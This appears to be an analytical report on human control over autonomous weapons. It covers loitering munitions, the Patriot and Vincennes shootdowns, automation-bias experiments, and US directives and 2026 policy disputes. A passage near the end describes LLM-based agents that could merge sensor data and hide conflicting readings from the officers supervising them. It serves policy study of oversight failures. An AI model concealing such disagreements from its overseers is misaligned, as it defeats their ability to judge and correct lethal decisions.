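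The label no longer applies when the software picks the target. It can be hard for an outside observer to tell whether the operator or the software did so, because the drone flies the last stretch by itself either way. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions release force without human approval in the terminal stage. Such reports could describe a drone following a target that its operator had locked, or a drone that found a target itself. The table separates these possibilities.

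| What the drone does without a link | What a person chose | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its last heading | A point ahead of the drone | Misses a target that moves |
| Follows a patch of the image | One object on the screen | Loses the object in shadow or under trees |
| Recognises the object and follows it | One object on the screen | Switches to a similar vehicle nearby |
| Searches an area for a type of target | A type, an area and a period | Attacks something that nobody has looked at |

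TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's* notes that holding a heading takes very little automation but works mainly against stationary targets. Azhnyuk says his newer software recognises a vehicle as it passes through shadow, where simpler software would lose the patch of pixels it was following. This ability to recognise vehicles makes the drone more likely to hit the target the pilot chose. It is also most of what a drone would need to find a vehicle by itself, so a better tracker can be a step towards target selection even if nobody uses it for that.

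CSIS reports that the maker of ZIR wants full autonomy, and that users can already load a mission to find and attack targets in a set zone without communication. CSIS does not report anyone using this capability in combat, and concludes that people still make the engagement decisions in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief similarly finds that most autonomy there is used for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. Russian developers say that the Tyuvik drone strikes autonomously after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

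Technical limits are one reason for this restraint. Bondar says the software can tell a tank from a person, but nobody has solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. A pilot may know the difference from the map, the radio or the previous hour's video, but a $70 module can't use any of these.

A test in western Ukraine involved a level of autonomy between following a target and choosing one. According to the Kyiv Independent, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which then had to find the car by itself. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes, but the operators didn't intervene and it eventually reached the car. The operators had chosen the specific car, but they had to trust the software to recognise it much later, when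 a similar car might have parked nearby.

### Harpy and other radar hunters

Weapons that find their own targets predate these drones. Israel Aerospace Industries developed Harpy, a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars, in the late 1980s, and Israel has exported it to countries including China and India. A crew programs a search area and launches Harpy from a canister on a truck. Harpy flies to the area and circles while its receiver searches for radar signals. When a signal matches one in its library, it dives at the source.

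Harpy's crew chooses a type of radar, an area and a period, but may not know whether any such radar is there, and nobody approves the specific radar it attacks. The human has authorised the attack in advance but is out of the loop when it happens. By contrast, a pilot who fires an ordinary radar-homing missile at a radar already on the display has chosen that radar and is in the loop. Harop, a later weapon from the same company, carries a camera, so an operator can look at the target and call off the attack.

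Harpy works with 1980s technology because its targets are radars, which emit signals it can detect. It doesn't need image recognition. It only has to compare signals against a library, as a self-protection jammer does. An error in the library usually makes a jammer respond uselessly or not at all, but it can lead Harpy to destroy an allied radar or one that guides airliners.

Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, much as Wood does, that people control autonomous weapons through the decisions they make before launch. This is fairly convincing when Harpy spends half an hour over a known air-defence site, but much less so when it spends several hours over a region where friendly units are moving. Deveraux would have commanders plan restrictions for each operation, and for a weapon like Harpy the most valuable restriction may be a short time limit.

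### The cable that keeps the pilot

A fibre-optic drone lets the pilot stay in control despite radio jamming, rather than lose the drone or let it finish the attack alone. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds behind it, with the other end plugged into the pilot's controls. Video and commands travel through the fibre as light, which a radio jammer cannot disrupt. The video stays clear even when the drone drops below the radio horizon, so the pilot can still turn it away a second before impact if a child steps into view.

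The fibre adds weight and limits the drone's range. A standard coated fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 km weighs about 1.4 kg without the spool. That is nearly half of what a drone with a 3 kg payload can carry, which leaves less for explosives or batteries. Every detour also uses up fibre, so the drone's range depends on its route.

The cable can catch on branches, power lines or fibres left by earlier drones, and a sharp turn can drag it into the propellers. If it snaps, the pilot loses the drone, as they would to jamming, unless it has terminal guidance. The enemy may also be able to follow the fibre back to the launch site. Both sides still use these drones in large numbers, mostly at ranges of 10 to 20 km, but a cable is impractical for a strike on a refinery 1,000 km away.

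A fibre-optic drone also still needs a pilot for every attack. An army that mainly wants to defeat jamming can often use a cable and keep its pilots in control, but a cable will not help it put a hundred drones in the air for each pilot. Azhnyuk sees full autonomy as a way to multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100", though he admits that mass deployment is not close.

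## Does a person who can stop the machine control it?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews could stop their system before it fired and could abort a missile already in flight. They still shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. By Hawley's count, there were 11 Patriot engagements in that campaign, so nearly one in five hit friendly aircraft. Both accidents began with a system error that people had a chance to correct.

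### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A Patriot battery cannot work without its radar, so the rules allowed it to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew accepted the classification, and the battery fired. Hawley does not state which mode the battery was in, though his account of what followed implies that it was in automatic mode.

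Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers in standby. The computer could still pick a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect this put a human back in the loop, because the battery would hold fire if no one acted.

The safeguard failed when electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile flew towards the false target and switched on its seeker, which found the F/A-18.

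Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Under the standby rule, switching the batteries to ready could launch a missile, but the person giving the order still thought it would only make them ready to fire. A human therefore took the last step before the launch without anyone having decided to shoot.

The crew could still have aborted the missile. An Army board of inquiry found that the crew had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley attributes this finding to hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had fired at an aircraft, since the system had identified the target as a ballistic missile. Being able to abort a shot gives operators little control if they believe the shot is correct.

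### Why nobody stepped in

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very bad at this. Operators with little to do notice an abnormal event later and take longer to understand it. Automation also adds components, so operators have more indicators to watch even though they have less to do.

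The Army had made the problem worse by teaching crews to trust Patriot without question. Training was short and aimed mainly at certifying people for duty. The board of inquiry criticised its emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley points out that a crew trained this way, like the software, copes with expected cases but fails on unusual ones. Such training removes the main reason for having a person there.

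Patriot's automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, so an operator who doubted one classification had few options short of halting the engagement.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", although the manual places the crew on the loop. American policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says nobody ever defined the term clearly, and that officials were satisfied with little more than a "warm body" at the console. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate, and suspects that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If so, longer courses would help but not solve the problem.

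Hawley explains well how supervision fails but gives little evidence of how often it does. Accident reports leave out the wrong shots that crews prevented, and he gives no count of those. He claims only that specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur, not when or how many. He has a good record of predicting the kinds of error. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

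### What it cost to restore approval

After the second accident, the Air Force required its own controller to approve every shot. The controller presumably had a better picture of friendly flights than a battery did. But if a battery has 30 seconds to decide and approval takes 40, the approval will come too late, however good the controller's judgement is.

The campaign never tested this trade because, by luck, no more ballistic missiles arrived. Patriot hit no more friendly aircraft, but it also launched nothing.

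The Army made its own changes, adding oversight to the steps before a launch, including incidents like those of 2003 in training, and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other posts before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script. He gives no error rates, so the changes may have helped somewhat, but they evidently did not solve the problem.

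### When people decided and were wrong

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain decided to fire. He had about four minutes from the first radar contact, far longer than most decision windows in missile defence.

In Bode and Watts's account, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. After the attack on the Stark the year before, the Navy had given captains more freedom to fire first. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They sent warnings, probably on channels that its pilots were not monitoring, and treated the silence as hostile.

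In the worst error, the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Aegis had first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed the label to 4131. The number 4474 went to a US Navy A-6 that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. The captain did not know about the change. The officer coordinating air defence could have checked the altitude on the system, which showed the airliner climbing, but did not.

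It was the first combat operation by an Aegis cruiser, and several senior people in its control room were reportedly uncomfortable with the computers.

The frigate Sides, which did not have Aegis, received the same radar data over a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. His specialists identified its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. This is the best evidence that human judgement could have prevented the disaster, although the Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not exchanging fire with gunboats.

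Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people reject sound advice from a machine. They write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the Pentagon's investigation, as Bode and Watts report it, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and that people had to do this. It is safer to say that Aegis had the correct altitude and that its crew misread it, partly because Aegis had renumbered the track without their noticing. Whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner depends on the rules the crew had written. For example, a rule limited to fast, very low missiles would not have applied to a climbing Airbus.

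Iran made a similar mistake with much less time. On 8 January 2020 a Tor-M1, a short-range missile launcher, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran and killed 176 people. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to a Revolutionary Guards commander, the air-defence network had warned the crew several times that cruise missiles were coming. The operator mistook the airliner for one of them and asked for permission to fire, but jamming or heavy network traffic kept the request from getting through. The operator had about ten seconds to decide and fired without permission.

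The Tor-M1 was operating alone, without a full picture of civilian traffic. The airliner's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor all suggested that it was a civilian aircraft.

This account comes from the organisation that fired the missiles, which had reason to blame one operator. If it is accurate, the operator was under orders to get permission before firing, but the launcher could fire without it. When the communications link fails, such a rule works only if the crew keeps obeying it while they believe a missile is about to hit them. A weapon that physically cannot fire without an outside signal would have enforced the rule, but it would be useless whenever an enemy jammed the signal.

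Removing the human operator would not have helped here. In automatic mode, the Tor-M1 reportedly targets everything it does not identify as friendly, which would probably have included the airliner.

Bode and Watts argue that attributing failures to "human error" protects the automation from scrutiny, because it blames people for failing at tasks that are close to impossible. The argument fits the Tor-M1's operator, who had ten seconds and poor information. It fits the Vincennes less well, because the crew had minutes and could have found the correct altitude by checking. The argument is also hard to apply to Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. That launcher too was operating apart from the radar and command vehicles that normally support it, but it remains uncertain how much its crew decided.

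### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). US Central Command said Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, in a statement quoted in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Central Command also announced an investigation. In September, Congressional Research Service data still attributed the three losses to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

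These accounts do not identify the weapon or its operating mode, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against automatic fire. A mixed attack of that kind is hard for any defence to handle because several types of real target are in the air along with friendly jets. Several aircraft were lost, so unless the shots came almost together, whatever went wrong continued after the first hit, and nobody corrected it in time to save the others.

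To assess the human role, an investigator would need to know whether the F-15Es were answering identification signals, what the Kuwaiti operators knew about American flights, and whether anyone had to approve each shot.

### What the experiments measured

Unlike accident reports, experiments can show how often people resist bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person looked at ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

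People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted them about half the time, regardless of their skill. If they rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they changed their answer in nearly half of the cases where the advice contradicted it.

People with some background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. Harder pictures raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7.

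Not all of this switching should be called automation bias. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The survey shows that people defer readily, but it doesn't show that they would do so against good evidence of their own.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

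| Group | People | Correct in practice | AI background (scale of 0 to 1) | Answers changed after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public in nine countries | about 9,000 | 53% | 0.23 | 23% |
| Young, university-educated public | 702 | 52% | 0.25 | 23% |
| West Point cadets | 236 | 77% | 0.41 | 14% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Kahn and colleagues give lower switching rates, 11.6% for the young public and 6.5% for the cadets, and do not reconcile the two sets. In both sets, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the young public. The cadets also responded more sensibly to what they knew about the adviser, switching in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it did not. The young public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

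To measure automation bias itself, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. That total appears to include trials with correct advice, which would be about half of them. If so, people followed nearly one in five of the wrong recommendations.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the cadets' better results, but accept that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets, as the table shows, were much better at recognising aircraft and so had less reason to take advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, and none of them was at a real console under attack. Still, an army can teach skill at the underlying task, and the result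 gives modest support to Hawley's view that supervisors need to be experts in the job itself.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. So as a weapon improves, its supervisor has fewer mistakes to catch but becomes less likely to catch each one.

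### When a veto does harm

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues against treating a human veto as the answer. Davidovic holds that whether a person makes a weapon safer is a factual question about that weapon, so if tests show that it works better alone, safety is no reason to add a human. Davidovic also sees no moral difference between choosing one target based on some body of evidence and telling a machine to attack everything that meets the same description on equally good evidence.

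A rough calculation shows how a veto can do harm. Let *e* be the share of the machine's proposed shots that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong shots that the supervisor stops, and *f* the share of correct shots that the supervisor stops by mistake. Let *W* be the harm from a wrong shot and *M* the harm from letting a real attacker through. The veto does more good than harm if

e × d × W > (1 − e) × f × M

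Suppose the machine is wrong once in 100 shots, and the supervisor stops half of the wrong shots and 2% of the right ones. In 1,000 engagements, the supervisor prevents 5 wrong shots and blocks about 20 right ones, so the veto is worth having only if a wrong shot is at least four times as bad as a blocked right one. Now suppose the machine improves tenfold and the supervisor, trusting it more, stops only a quarter of its errors. The veto is then worth having only if a wrong shot is at least 80 times as bad. These numbers are invented, but they show how a veto can start to do more harm than good as a weapon becomes more accurate.

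The calculation depends on knowing the error rate, *e*, and Patriot shows that a military can misjudge it. In 2003 the Army believed Patriot was very reliable, and it had spent a decade training crews on that belief. Davidovic's argument applies only to a weapon that works better without a person "as a matter of empirical fact". A military that has tested its weapon mostly on expected targets may not know whether the weapon meets that condition. When the error rate is uncertain and a mistake could destroy an airliner, it is reasonable to keep even a mediocre supervisor, provided there is time for that person to intervene.

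Davidovic also argues that oversight can be an illusion even when the operator has plenty of time and a clear explanation. In CODE, an American project, one person supervises a group of drones, drawing a search area, confirming each target and accepting the plan of attack. Davidovic questions this apparent control because developers test such a weapon together with its operators and adjust both until the results are good.

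In a hypothetical test, operators keep rejecting correct identifications whenever an object resembling a school bus is nearby. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, the operators agree with the machine more often, and accuracy goes up. Approval is now weaker evidence of the operator's judgement, because the developers have removed a reason to disagree.

This is a problem, but it is not an argument against human approval itself. If the object were a school bus, the operator would need the detail that the developers removed. The change improves the average result but makes the veto useless in a case where people want one. Developers could measure this by also testing situations in which the machine is wrong.

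Someone who has made a terrible mistake may still want people to make the decision to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, it hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but in close ground combat, where a child by a roadside may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, he would still leave the lethal decision to people.

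He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons at high altitude, on the open ocean and in "structured airspace". The distinction is reasonable, but the structure helps only if the operator has an accurate picture of the airspace. A crew without a good view of the traffic shot down Flight 752 even though it was in a civilian corridor.

Newer software could weaken a person's veto before any information reaches them. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers agents that use large language models to combine battlefield data. Such an agent could decide which sensors to trust and what to look for next. If a radar measured a vehicle at 45 mph and a camera measured one at 38, the agent might conclude they were the same vehicle. An officer would then see one vehicle on the screen and might never learn that the sensors had disagreed.

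Davidovic argues that human judgement becomes ineffective wherever such agents do this work, and that armies cannot justify using them this way in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone with this. Hidden processing is not new. In 1988 Aegis renumbered a track without the ship's captain knowing, but that was a single change that investigators could trace afterwards. A supervisor would find it much harder to anticipate an agent that interprets data differently as the context changes, and would need time to read a display listing every choice it had made.

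### Which remedies have evidence?

The evidence is strongest for training, though most of it is indirect. The cadets were better at the task and deferred less, and Hawley's experience also supports it. He wants crews to practise on "tough cases" over a long period and learn from experience when to trust the system. He also notes that simulators are poor at reproducing the extreme situations in which a supervisor matters most. Mistakes in later Patriot tests suggest that adding a few scenarios to an old course is not enough.

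Redesigned displays can help, but they can also make matters worse. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy supported seven years of research and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error, though Bode and Watts do not report a measured effect. When Vallières and colleagues added a table of changes to a radar display, more hostile aircraft got through. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti (2025), who found that the most effective designs get people to check the machine's output independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. An independent check takes time, so it suits a slow drone far better than a supersonic missile.

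Narrower firing criteria can limit the harm from an inattentive supervisor, for example by allowing a weapon to fire automatically only at objects that no airliner resembles. But this works only when the sensors have detected a real object. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which is already a narrow category, and the false track still met the criteria.

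*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that passive monitoring is not enough and proposes compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds, enforced reviews and logs of every decision. The paper does not test the scheme, and the launcher standby rule of 2003 shows how such checkpoints could go wrong. A checkpoint helps if the person there has information that the crew lacks, knows exactly what their approval will set off, and can be reached in time. The tactical director did not know that "ready" meant "fire", and the Tor-M1's operator could not reach anyone.

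Bode and Watts propose that international law require operators to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine's choices. They call rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea". An army could check all three conditions by inserting false tracks and misidentified airliners into exercises without warning and counting how many the crews stop the system from attacking. Because a crew that vetoed every attack would catch every error, the army would also have to count the real attackers that crews wrongly let through.

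## How have official rules on human control changed?

The main American rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012, and a successor in that post, Kathleen Hicks, reissued it in January 2023. The reissue was the directive's first major update, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text.

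The central requirement is the same in both versions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule governs weapon design and does not require anyone to approve each shot.

The directive also does not ban any kind of weapon. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon could still develop and deploy autonomous weapons under the new text, as under the old one. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Mines are one of the oldest out-of-the-loop weapons, since nobody can intervene before they explode, but they fall under other policies.

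### How the senior review works

The directive sets up a senior review of autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check whether the design allows for human judgement and whether the weapon will finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended. They also check how the design accounts for risk to anything that is not a target. The developers must have test plans and a preliminary legal review.

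The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. By then the developers must have tested it under realistic conditions and shown that trained operators can use it properly. They must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

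The US Army's extension of Patriot's automatic mode from Scuds to other targets is the sort of change a fresh review should examine, but Patriot belongs to a class of weapons that the directive exempts.

### What escapes the review

The exemption in the Department of Defense's 2023 text covers operator-supervised weapons that attack "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must be defending a staffed base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft. "Materiel" means equipment, so they may not select people as targets, though they presumably may fire at a crewed aircraft.

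An exempt weapon still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review, and officials should record why it qualifies. A commander who wants to use it for a purpose the exemption doesn't cover, such as an attack, must get specific approval first.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a narrower exemption. The table shows how both texts apply to the kinds of weapon described earlier.

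| Weapon and use | Senior review under the 2012 text? | Senior review under the 2023 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, defending its own crewed ship | No | No |
| Supervised battery on one ship, defending another crewed ship over a network | Probably, since the text covered only "onboard" defence of ships | No |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed boat | Yes | No |
| Jammer that chooses which radars to jam | No | No |
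| Loitering munition that hunts for radars by itself, like Harpy | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised weapon that selects people as targets | Yes | Yes |

The exemption removes the review when a supervisor has the least time to act. A weapon qualifies partly because the attack it faces is too fast or too large for ordinary approval, and an attack that fast may leave the supervisor in control only in name. The directive does not guarantee the supervisor a minimum amount of time to step in.

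There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The weapons shoot at incoming missiles and drones, a delay may kill the people they defend, and navies have used some of them since 1980. Making three of the Pentagon's most senior officials approve the concept of Phalanx again would be odd. But in each of the two Patriot accidents of 2003, a supervised battery shot down a friendly aircraft after mistaking it for a missile, so a weapon can endanger friendly pilots even if it is defensive and has been in use for a long time.

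### What the 2023 revision changed

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new and more loosely worded than the rest, as it does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat can therefore go without the senior review even if the attacks it faces are slow and there is nobody aboard to protect. The drafters may have assumed that such attacks would be urgent, but they did not write that condition into this exemption as they did in the neighbouring one.

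The 2023 revision also dropped a sentence from the 2012 text that barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from picking new targets if it lost its link, for example through jamming. The practical difference is probably small, because a drone that picks its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs the review unless an exemption applies. But designers now have to work out from the definitions a restriction that was explicit in the 2012 text.

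In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the review. The 2012 text allowed this too, except for the legal review. The new waiver clause has no such exception, although another part of the directive requires legal reviews of all these weapons.

The drafters also clarified that minimizing failures does not mean getting the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This is sensible, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

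Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, concluded that the new directive revised the old policy without radically changing it. It seems right about the main principle, but it understates how much the exemptions grew.

It is unclear whether the review has ever blocked a weapon. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to a report quoted by Human Rights Watch. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, developers had designed theirs to avoid it, or the reviews were secret. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report annually on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to give notice of any waiver, so the congressional defence committees should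 know more than the public does.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the new edition, which is unclassified but not public. The latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News obtained the 2026 edition and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried.

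A new chapter on the future describes current systems as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person starts each action. It predicts that these will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which this report calls human-on-the-loop control. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which this report would class as out-of-the-loop control.

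The passage is less definite than it may sound. Targeting includes much more than firing, and an "action" started by software could mean pointing a camera at a suspicious truck. The phrase "may require" is a prediction. Doctrine also does not exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for what their forces attack. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

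Even so, a military doctrine shapes what officers plan for and what they ask industry to build. This one described full autonomy as something the United States might need rather than something to avoid. Whether adversaries' progress leaves the United States no choice is a separate question.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The first statement is compatible with the new chapter because it describes the present, while the chapter concerns the future. Its meaning also depends on which decisions count as critical.

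The second statement is harder to accept because Phalanx and Patriot, in automatic mode, both select a missile and shoot at it. The Pentagon can be right only if "AI technologies" excludes older software that follows fixed rules. That distinction doesn't change how much a supervisor can do in the last few seconds, though it may matter to an engineer.

### The June memorandum and the overdue update

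On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

By early December, three months after the deadline, no public report of a new directive had appeared. One could still exist, since the Pentagon had approved its targeting doctrine without announcing it and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. But the law requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, so a finished revision would be hard to keep secret for long. Until one appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to the policy in force.

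The memorandum does not specify whether the update should demand more human control or less. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. Both a person who approves every shot and one who can only switch the weapon off after its first mistake have that ability, so the definition would fit either a stricter directive or a looser one.

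Assessments of the memorandum differ. The American privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, emphasise that it makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI. This continues an old principle, but it works only if commanders understand the machines they answer for.

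### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. In 2026 the company and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use the models, which led to a legal dispute. Anthropic insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that a human should make the final decision to use force.

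Anthropic wanted a stricter rule than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which lets a fully autonomous weapon enter service if it passes the senior review. Anthropic's condition would have kept a human in the loop for every use of force that involved its models.

The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note that many people took this as a response to Anthropic. The White House also wants contracts to prevent companies from disabling or degrading an AI system that troops depend on, or from materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval.

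The government has a strong argument about weapons already in use. A commander cannot rely on software that the supplier might switch off during a battle because it objects to the mission, and voters did not choose the supplier to decide how the country fights. The argument is weaker against a company that declines in advance to sell its product for work it thinks the product cannot do safely. The government would be wise to ask why, as an airline would if a brake maker refused to certify its brakes for aircraft.

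Tests could also check Amodei's claim about reliability. If models had passed realistic trials with misleading targets and broken sensors, that part of his objection would no longer be convincing, though he could still argue that a person ought to make the decision. Ending the contract would settle who decides without showing whether the technology is ready.

### What the Senate committee proposed

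On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense policy bill for fiscal 2027. Its provisions would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including the senior review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A defense secretary can rewrite the directive, as the June memorandum required, but would need Congress to change those provisions once they became law.

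The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it some content. A weapon would have to:

- let human operators supervise it and step in or end its operation
- have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets

Read literally, the first of these would be a large change. A weapon like Harpy, which searches for targets out of contact with its crew, could pass the current review if it stopped by itself at a set time and place, but it could not let an operator step in. The effect would depend largely on the final wording and on whether lawyers accepted an automatic time limit as a way of ending the operation.

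The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful part of the draft, because accident reports leave out the wrong shots that supervisors prevent. A good record of near misses would show how many of these there are, provided crews reported them honestly.

The only outright ban would prevent AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left it out.

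The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text was a draft that both chambers of Congress would have to agree on before any of it became law.

### Who would enforce the rules?

The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. That same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. With far fewer testers, weapons could easily get less scrutiny under the stricter rule than they do under the present one.

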